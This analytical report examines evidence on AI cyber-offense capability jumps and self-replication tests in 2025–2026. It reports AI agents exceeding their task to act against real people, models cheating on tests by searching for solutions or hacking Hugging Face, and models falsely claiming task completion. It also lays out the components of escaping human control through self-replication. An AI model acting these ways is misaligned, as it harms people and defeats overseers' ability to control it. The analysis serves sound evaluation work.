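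Companies' internal tests show an even steeper rise around the same time. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) notes that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. On CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web applications, the score rose from 40% to 80%.

Percentage scores exaggerate such turns because they rise slowly near zero, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%, even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate. Converting the Cybench scores to odds gives a fairer picture. The odds tripled as the score rose from 10% to 25%, then grew almost 14-fold as it rose from 25% to 82%. If the odds are proportional to the time horizon (a slope of 1), the time horizon doubled about 1.6 times in the first nine or ten months and 3.8 times in roughly the next year. So its doubling time fell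 from about six months to about three.

Cybench therefore supports a real speed-up, but a much milder one than the graph suggests. The conversion is rough because it treats all 40 problems as equally long. The scores are also hard to compare exactly, because some cover only a subset of the problems and the models ran in different scaffolds. The problems and many of their solutions are public, so a model may have seen an answer during training. The benchmark's maintainers have lowered some older scores for this reason. Several times, Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions.

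The best score on Cybench was 82% in late 2025, which left little room for the benchmark to show another large jump in hacking ability.

### Results since summer 2026

The newest results from AISI's narrow tasks are for GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, whose weights anyone can download. On all four difficulty levels, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. During 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

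This gap is one measure of the adaptation buffer, because developers can monitor and block users of a closed model, but not people who have downloaded a model's weights. GLM-5.2 matched the models released just before the April jump, so it doesn't show how long an open model needs to match Mythos Preview. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four months, even a gradual rise in capabilities leaves defenders little time to adapt.

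People with little security training have also quickly become able to solve harder tasks with AI. RAND, an American research organisation, gave volunteers eight hours to attempt a set of capture-the-flag tasks with the best chatbots of August 2025. Most of them, including some with a background in security, failed the harder tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that users without any security expertise can now solve all of these tasks with AI agents. The models improved at the same time as people moved from asking a chatbot for advice to letting an agent do the work, so the change looks abrupt from the user's side.

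AISI's own series was interrupted in the second half of the year. In August, it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

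By then, short, separate tasks could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports both models' results on a cyber range with no deliberately planted way in.

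## Long attack simulations and the 2026 jump in exploit development

In a cyber range, unlike in AISI's short tasks, a model that gets stuck at one step never reaches the later ones. Until April 2026, no model had completed either of AISI's two ranges. Claude Mythos Preview then completed one in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the model completed both.

AISI has published the most results for "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a site that also has industrial control equipment. Models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.6.

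Real networks can be much harder to attack than the simulated ones, which have no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

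The table gives results on "The Last Ones" with the 100-million-token limit. The July figures come from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran the tests jointly with AISI. The figure for Opus 4.5 is approximate, based on AISI's finding that the model got about as far as GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps.

| Model | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
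|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed was already rising fast before April, though a count of complete attacks shows the ability appearing suddenly that month. Opus 4.6 got about five steps further than Opus 4.5, which came out less than three months earlier, and Mythos Preview got another six steps further two months later. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from an AI policy institute, also describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump. The step counts look more like a short, steep rise than a single jump, and a model was already getting halfway by February.

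The climb was steeper than in the 10-million-token tests described earlier, where models gained only about eight steps in 18 months. Part of the difference comes from the token budget, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

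A first success in only ten attempts is weak evidence that a model is more capable. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally likely to finish, and they completed three of twenty attempts between them, all three completions would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten by chance. The step counts make chance a less likely explanation for the result on "The Last Ones". For "Cooling Tower", AISI has published only the completions, not step counts.

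A failure to complete a range can also be misleading about which skill is missing. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of "Cooling Tower", so its failure was not evidence about whether it could have handled the industrial part. Claims that a model was the first to complete a range apply only to models running in AISI's simple scaffold. According to IAPS, smaller models from as early as late 2024 have completed other cyber ranges when researchers gave them additional tools and software to coordinate the attack.

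### A chain of 32 steps

The formula for long arithmetic answers, described earlier, applies here too. If a model gets through each step independently with the same probability p, it completes all 32 with probability p^32. The average number of steps it completes is

p + p² + p³ + … + p^32

because it completes step k only if it has succeeded k times in a row.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
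|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1% | 7 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |

A model that fails at 13% of steps will almost never finish an attack. Cutting the failure rate to 3.7% raises its completion rate to the three in ten that AISI first measured for Mythos Preview, and cutting it by another two percentage points doubles the completion rate. On this account, a model can go from almost never completing attacks to completing them most of the time without any dramatic internal change.

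Mythos Preview's results don't quite fit the formula, though. If all steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of its attempts should complete 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with the formula's prediction of about 12.

With ten attempts, that could be luck, but other models' results show the same pattern. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that it would finish about 22% of its attempts, but it finished none. Its best attempt ended at step 22, although the same average implies that a third of its attempts would go further. Kimi K3's average implies a completion rate of 25%, but it finished one attempt in ten. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps, which implies a rate of 80%, but their measured rates were 60% and 70%.

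The most likely explanation is that some of the later steps are much harder than the rest. Some attempts being better than others from start to finish can't explain it, because that would make complete attacks more common for a given average, not rarer.

If one or two hard steps hold models back, a model that learns to pass them will start completing attacks while its average progress rises only modestly. That would be a real jump in a narrow skill, but small gains in reliability at the same steps would produce much the same results. AISI cautions that how far a model gets through the range doesn't show why it stalls, since it may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going. Earlier models often failed to keep a plan going, losing track of the operation and repeating approaches that had already failed.

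### An index of hacking ability

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in finding software flaws and in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The organisations that received the model were to secure their software first, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Epoch AI tested the claim in June by combining about fifteen sets of public results into one index. They include AISI's short tasks and ranges, Cybench, and several newer tests of exploit development. No model has taken all of them, so averaging the scores would reward models that happened to take the easy ones. Epoch AI instead adapted a method from educational testing, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams:

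score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function used for METR's time horizons, C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the test. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the published scores, and C is the model's index score. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

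Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that have the same difficulty but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model must gain about 13 index points for its expected score to rise from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points. The same improvement in a model can therefore look abrupt on one test and gradual on another.

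The formula also predicts that models of different ability will get similar scores on a nearly saturated test. With a slope of 0.21, a model 15 points above the test's difficulty should score about 96%, and one 25 points above should score over 99%. Flawed questions or a few lucky attempts could easily hide this difference of less than four percentage points.

Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the leading models' scores since early 2025. The leads given earlier, about seven months for Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5, are measured against this line. It already includes the faster progress of the reasoning models, so both leads would be longer against an older, slower trend.

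Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a test that Anthropic built, so the index and the range results are partly the same evidence. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws, but its makers think only 60–70% can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This choice had little effect on the results as long as the ceiling was at least 50%.

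Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a newer version of the index that adds 34 cyber tests. Its scale is tied to that of Epoch AI's general index, so it can show one-off jumps but not whether hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities over the long run.

### Two versions of one model

Some people doubted the leap because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch AI found that the scores were similar because many of the tests were close to saturated and some of the results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The checkpoint that Glasswing participants received on 7 April was much stronger.

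AISI's results fit this account. Its first tests appear to have used the early checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same rate as GPT-5.5. The checkpoint that completed "Cooling Tower" was the one that went to Glasswing.

If the early checkpoint matched GPT-5.5, about four months of the seven-month lead came from further work on the same model. If Anthropic had released both checkpoints, a graph by release date would show two smaller steps instead of one large one. The total gain would be the same, but defenders would have had a warning before the second step.

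### Exploiting flaws

The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploit development. Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites a direct comparison in a reply to critics titled *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* On flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.

An exploit works only if every stage of it works, so a count of finished exploits can exaggerate progress, just as a count of complete attacks on a range can. The ninetyfold increase in two months may therefore be less of a discontinuity than it appears.

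ExploitBench is a better check because it gives partial credit. Its 41 tasks use real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code, and a model earns points for each of 16 capabilities it gains, up to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview's score jumped here too, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation.

Results can look different when measured by total credit than by the number of tasks on which a model reaches the top level. In July tests, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. But it reached the top level on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

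By August, leading models scored almost the same on the older tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores on CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 84.5%, Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. But GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, so CyberGym alone was not enough to judge whether open models had caught up.

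The cost of an exploit also matters to defenders. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Mythos produced a set of Windows exploits for about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. People can need days or weeks to develop a sophisticated exploit. By October, open-weight models could also develop exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

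### Finding flaws

It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test that measured this skill alone, so the evidence comes mainly from counts of flaws found in real software.

Epoch AI (2026) tracks the flaws that 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, publish in the public register of known flaws. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, these organisations had never published more than about 490 serious flaws in a month. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

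But people were also searching much harder. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI started a similar effort. An organisation that spends ten times as much looking for flaws will probably find more of them with any competent model. The timing is also imprecise, because companies often publish a flaw well after finding it.

Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the two causes. Its developers fixed 25 security flaws in January, about 65 a month in February and March with the help of Opus 4.6, and 423 in April. Wiblin's estimate implies that Mythos Preview found about 230 of the April flaws. The remaining 190 or so are nearly three times the monthly total for February and March. So both the new model and the extra effort seem to have mattered a great deal, though Wiblin was judging the figures by eye.

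The best-known counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI reasonably takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had too few flaws left for a much better model to find more than a good one would.

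Earlier progress supports Epoch AI's view. According to IAPS, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and for most of 2025 reports of such discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 found more than 500. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws. The steepest part of this rise may have begun before Mythos Preview, although the counts don't show how much computing power each search used.

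Mythos Preview seems better at telling real flaws from apparent ones. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both noticed that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because a model that can build a working exploit can check whether a flaw is real. Human reviewers then waste less time, so getting better at building exploits may speed up the search for flaws even if the model is no better at spotting suspicious code.

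### What the sceptics dispute

Some sceptics accept that Mythos is capable but doubt that it changes much. James Lewis, a fellow at the policy institute CEPA, argues that it mainly makes attacks cheaper. Lewis thinks that countries such as the US, China and Russia have probably had similar abilities for years, and that advanced criminals already succeed so often that better tools will add little. Lewis expects Mythos to help weaker states and less skilled criminals most, causing a surge in cybercrime, and attributes some of the alarm to a deliberate public relations campaign.

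This argument is about how much damage the model could do, and it is compatible with a large jump in AI capability. A model can go from far below expert level to near it within a few months, even if governments have employed experts all along. The fall in cost also gives a new capability to anyone who could never have afforded those experts.

Others pointed out that no catastrophe had followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. Wiblin replied that safeguards might be working, that many break-ins stay hidden for a long time, and that attackers can be slow to adopt new tools. All of these are possible, but they mean that the absence of attacks doesn't support either side.

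By late July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three previously unknown flaws. This is strong evidence that such abilities aren't limited to simulations, though it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was a jump.

The critics were right about some of the claims. In April, Wiblin described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but later withdrew this because iPhones are especially hard to break into and because finding serious flaws in a system doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them into a successful attack.

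Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cyber agencies of five allied governments that nobody can keep these abilities from malicious users any longer. That was premature for exploit development, because Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models in tests the following month. But in October, GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index, so restricting access to a model like Mythos Preview delays malicious users for a limited time.

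### After Mythos Preview

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend in April, the trend would have reached its level in about November. If progress had paused until then, the leading models would have been back on the old trend.

Progress continued without a pause after Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better, succeeding 36.7% of the time on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. A gain of that size in two months could be consistent with progress returning to its old pace from a higher level.

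The next step was much larger. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

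A change of category is weak evidence of a jump, because even a gradual rise crosses a threshold at some point. The test results are better evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the finished model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
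| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection (short tasks) | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so the odds of success rose by a factor of about 3.5. The challenges use real products, so the gain can't come from learning to spot weaknesses that a test designer planted. But the gain was uneven, with no improvement in evading detection. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which suggests that the model may fall short of at least part of OpenAI's definition of "Critical".

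Comparing two models from one company overstates the jump at the frontier, because GPT-5.6 Sol was behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench. The odds of success rose by a factor of about two and a half from Mythos 5's 36.7%, compared with nearly four from GPT-5.6 Sol's score. That is still a bigger increase than the one from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, though a test with ten scenarios is too small to express the increase reliably in months.

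The leading models therefore probably stayed above the old trend. If Mythos Preview's lead was only three months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the old trend would have reached its level by July. Whether the leading models were still above the trend would then depend on how much more capable GPT-6 Astra was than Mythos Preview. The large gains on Irregular's tests suggest that it was much more capable.

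It is harder to say whether progress became faster or jumped twice. Release schedules alone can produce a small gain between two large ones, so that pattern does not establish that progress jumped. METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models, described earlier, favour a lasting increase in the general pace of progress since late 2025, but no comparable series of unreleased models is public for hacking alone.

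Some of the tests that showed the jump can no longer measure another jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, and in July the best models already got, on average, within four steps of the end of "The Last Ones". FrontierCyber can measure more improvement, because models had not solved most of its medium and hard challenges or any of its elite ones.

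## Tests of self-replication, by component and as a whole

An AI model that could copy itself from one computer to the next would be hard to shut down, because switching off any one machine would leave the other copies running. Hacking skill is only part of what this would take. AISI's *RepliBench*, a collection of tests from April 2025, breaks the problem into four capabilities:

- **Obtaining weights:** extracting the model's own weights (the numbers that define it) from the systems that hold them.
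- **Obtaining resources:** acquiring computing power, or the money to pay for it.
- **Replicating onto compute:** installing a working copy on new machines.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

AISI worked backwards from a successful replication, splitting each requirement into smaller ones until it reached skills it could test. This produced 20 evaluations, which models attempt in sealed-off environments, with simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible.

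AISI first tested seven frontier models. The best of them was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. A model can meet that threshold with about a 7% chance of success per attempt, which may be enough for a step it can retry freely but isn't enough where one failed attempt would expose the model.

The models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable server. Every model failed the identity checks that financial services use, and most struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

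### Rising scores on the components

AISI tracks progress over time with 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5% of its attempts at them, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%. The odds of success therefore rose at least 28-fold, which is nearly five doublings in a little over two years, or about one every six months. AISI's software tasks gave a similar pace under the same rough conversion. On average, replication skills seem to have improved about as fast as performance on other autonomous work, though this estimate is also based on only two endpoints.

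The average also hides large differences between the components. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and much weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access afterwards. To succeed outside the laboratory, a model would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing, which AISI judged unlikely.

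### Why the weakest part matters most

Suppose a model succeeds at the four parts 90%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. If the parts are independent, its chance of completing all four is the product, as with the steps of a simulated attack:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 6%

If the last figure rises to 70% and nothing else changes, the product becomes about 45%. The table adds some other invented cases.

| Model | Weights | Resources | Copying | Persistence | Average of the parts | Whole task |
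|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% | 2% | 38% | 0.2% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 80% | 10% | 67.5% | 6% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 77.5% | 10% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 77.5% | 32% |
| E | 90% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 82.5% | 45% |

B's average is almost 30 points higher than A's, but B still nearly always fails to replicate, while E's average is only 15 points higher than B's and E succeeds almost half the time. C and D have the same average, but D is three times as likely to replicate, a difference that an evaluator who reports only the average would miss.

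In practice the parts won't be independent, since a model that plans well will probably do better at all of them. But a model can't complete the whole task more often than it completes the part it fails most. However the failures overlap, the success rate on the whole task must lie between zero and 10% when persistence is at 10%, and between 30% and 70% when persistence is at 70%. So the whole-task score jumps from B to E even if the parts aren't independent.

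This is also why AISI uses the component tests to conclude that a model probably can't replicate, but not that it can. If replication requires all four capabilities, a model that lacks one will probably fail. A model that passes every component test may still fail at the whole task, because small chances of failure add up across the components and because each test starts from a position the model would otherwise have to reach by itself. The tests are also easier than the real actions they stand for.

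Even a model that fails one of the component tests might be able to replicate itself. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others refused after identifying the environment as simulated, so a low score doesn't always mean a missing skill. A model might also manage without one of the four parts. For example, it doesn't need to steal weights that anyone can download, and it doesn't need money if it runs on other people's computers. AISI therefore limits its claim to the routes it analyzed.

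### Early tests at METR and DeepMind

METR had tested for replication two years earlier, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install oneself on new systems, and change strategy when something fails. They left out stealing the weights because they wanted to know what a model could do if its weights had already been leaked or stolen.

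Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each 12 tasks, all easier than replication itself. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts, spread over the four easiest tasks, and partly succeeded in three more. The researchers concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate.

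The researchers were much less confident about the next generation of models. Many failures came from agents getting stuck in repetitive loops, a weakness that a small change in training or scaffold might remove. They had chosen tasks with a variety of obstacles so that an improvement in one skill wouldn't abruptly change all the scores. Even so, they knew of no evidence that results on such tests improve continuously as models get larger.

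Google DeepMind ran similar tests of what it calls self-proliferation on its Gemini 1.0 models. In 2024 it published milestones for scoring partial progress on these tests. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the models, agents built on them were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks.

### A "red line" in December 2024

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai then announced that two weaker models could already replicate (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested open models from Meta and Alibaba with about 70 billion parameters each, and told them to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". An attempt succeeded if it left a separate working copy running. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine of ten.

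Pan and colleagues' task was much narrower than METR's or AISI's. The agent started in a folder that already held its weights and code, on a machine with enough computing power for two copies. It didn't have to earn money, obtain access to anything or keep the copy running against attempts to stop it. In AISI's terms, the task tested only the copying. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions require a system to earn money and acquire hardware, and they leave those to future work.

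The Fudan team has a reasonable defence, because OpenAI and DeepMind had mostly tested separate sub-tasks, such as installing an open model. The Fudan agents had to plan and finish an entire job, and the copy had to be able to do everything the original could. In two of the successful demonstrations, a copy went on to make another copy. The companies had also published few details of their scaffolds, so outsiders couldn't tell whether better ones would have raised the scores.

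| Requirement | METR, 2023 | Fudan, December 2024 | RepliBench, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Not required | Supplied | Tested separately |
| Obtain money or computing power | Required | Supplied | Tested separately |
| Install a working copy | Required | Tested | Tested separately |
| Keep going afterwards | Must adapt to setbacks | Not tested | Tested separately |
| Conclusion | Far from capable | Red line crossed | Not yet capable of every part |

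The conclusions alone suggest that models gained the ability to self-replicate in December 2024 and lost it four months later. Both findings can be right, because a model that can restart its own software on a machine it already controls may still be unable to obtain a machine of its own. The Fudan result is good evidence that ordinary open models could copy themselves, but it doesn't support the claim that they had crossed the line the companies were worried about, which involves surviving outside human control.

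In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to mid-2025 and rated autonomous replication "speculative", their label for evidence too weak or conflicting to support a judgement. The Fudan work and RepliBench had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies, on replication or other risks, gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in the real world. They add that this limitation may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test.

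In March 2025, the Fudan group reported testing 32 models on much the same task (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the success rate rose from 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 70% for one with 123 billion. All 11 scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, and the group describes replication as emerging above that threshold.

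The threshold may be partly an effect of the scoring. Each model had only ten attempts, and only a working copy counted, so some models below the threshold could have had a weak form of the ability. The researchers divided the task into four milestones, and milestone scores for the models that always failed would show whether they had been getting closer to success.

### Whole-task results in 2026

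In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested hacking and copying together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI model on it. Open models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied an open model instead.

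Three Claude models, released over nine months, took the same test in the same scaffold. The table gives the success rate at each stage among attempts that reached it, excluding attempts in which the model refused.

| Stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copy the weights across | 22% | 86% | 100% |
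| Start the copy | 50% | 81% | 97% |
| Get the copy to respond | 50% | 23% | 85% |
| **Whole task** | **6%** | **16%** | **81%** |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so a test of hacking alone would have shown no progress. Opus 4.5 was almost four times as good as Opus 4 at moving the weights, but the whole-task rate rose by only ten percentage points because most of its copies never responded. Opus 4.6 largely fixed that last stage, and the whole-task rate jumped. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 at the last stage alone, it would have completed about 60% of its attempts, so that stage accounts for roughly two-thirds of the jump.

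On METR's software tasks, the same two models' time horizons differed by 1.3 doublings, possibly no more than the existing trend would predict. In Palisade's test, the odds of success rose 21-fold, or more than four doublings. A modest general improvement can raise the odds this much on a single task if it removes the main obstacle.

OpenAI's models show a similar jump. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 combined attempts, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 attempts it did not refuse. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%.

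The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had a single simple weakness, no active defences and hardware that could run a large model, and the agent knew which server to attack. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving models of hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention, and that few machines could run the most capable ones.

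These objections apply more to the level of risk than to the jump, because all three Claude models faced the same easy conditions. They also don't show how a model would do at the parts Palisade didn't test, such as finding suitable machines and staying on them.

By then, leading companies had stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it from the relevant thresholds in its safety policy in stages between 2024 and 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Companies now have less reason to test every new model for self-replication, which makes a jump between models easier to miss.

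### Small models and ordinary devices

Other researchers have since shown that replication does not require large models or well-equipped servers. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes a prototype from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. The prototype runs AI models on the computers it takes over and uses those models to work out how to spread further.

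*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes that Anthropic published in October, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. One 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. The much larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. The simplification included removing some security steps, according to a Reuters report on the study in The Express Tribune (2026).

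The study seems to conflict with Palisade's finding five months earlier that an open model with 27 billion parameters completed a third of its attempts. The tests differ much as the Fudan test and RepliBench did. Palisade's agents had to copy a model onto one powerful server with a simple weakness, while Anthropic's had to cope with a range of unfamiliar and much weaker devices. A model of a given size could therefore be judged capable in May but not in October.

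Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicating models may be possible soon after. If many of the individual steps already work, the remaining problem is to make fewer mistakes when combining them. The calculation for models A to E suggests that success on the whole task could then rise much faster than the component scores. But the historical rate of improvement in general ability is a poor guide to when the last obstacle will disappear, so the estimated date is less certain than the trend toward replication.

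Spreading also requires more than making one copy. The number of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. A copy that gets k attempts, each with probability p of success, leaves about k × p successors. With five attempts, a success rate of 19% gives 0.95 successors and the copies die out, while a rate of 21% gives 1.05 and they multiply.

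Air and colleagues measured how often copies of one open model succeeded in attacking further servers with different weaknesses. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, a copy would need an average of more than five attempts to produce one new copy on the first server and about 16 on the third. Given a single instruction, a smaller model completed a chain of three copies on separate machines in under three hours. The number of attempts a copy would get on real networks depends mainly on persistence. This was one of the weakest components for the models AISI tested, and Palisade's test left it out.

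## Forecasts checked against what happened

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Anyone can check this forecast because it gives a date. Few forecasts about dangerous skills are that specific. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous capability tests included expert forecasts, but checking such forecasts requires running the same tests on later models. Forecasts about public benchmarks are much easier to check because companies report new scores with almost every release.

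### Predicting scores from general ability

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used this pattern to build a method called observational scaling laws. They calculated the weighted combination of published benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. This one number accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores.

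Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used the idea to make dated forecasts in two steps:

general ability = c × release date + d

benchmark score = σ(e × general ability + f)

σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time horizons, and c, d, e and f are numbers fitted to the data. The S-curve uses all the models, while the straight line uses only those that led the field when they came out.

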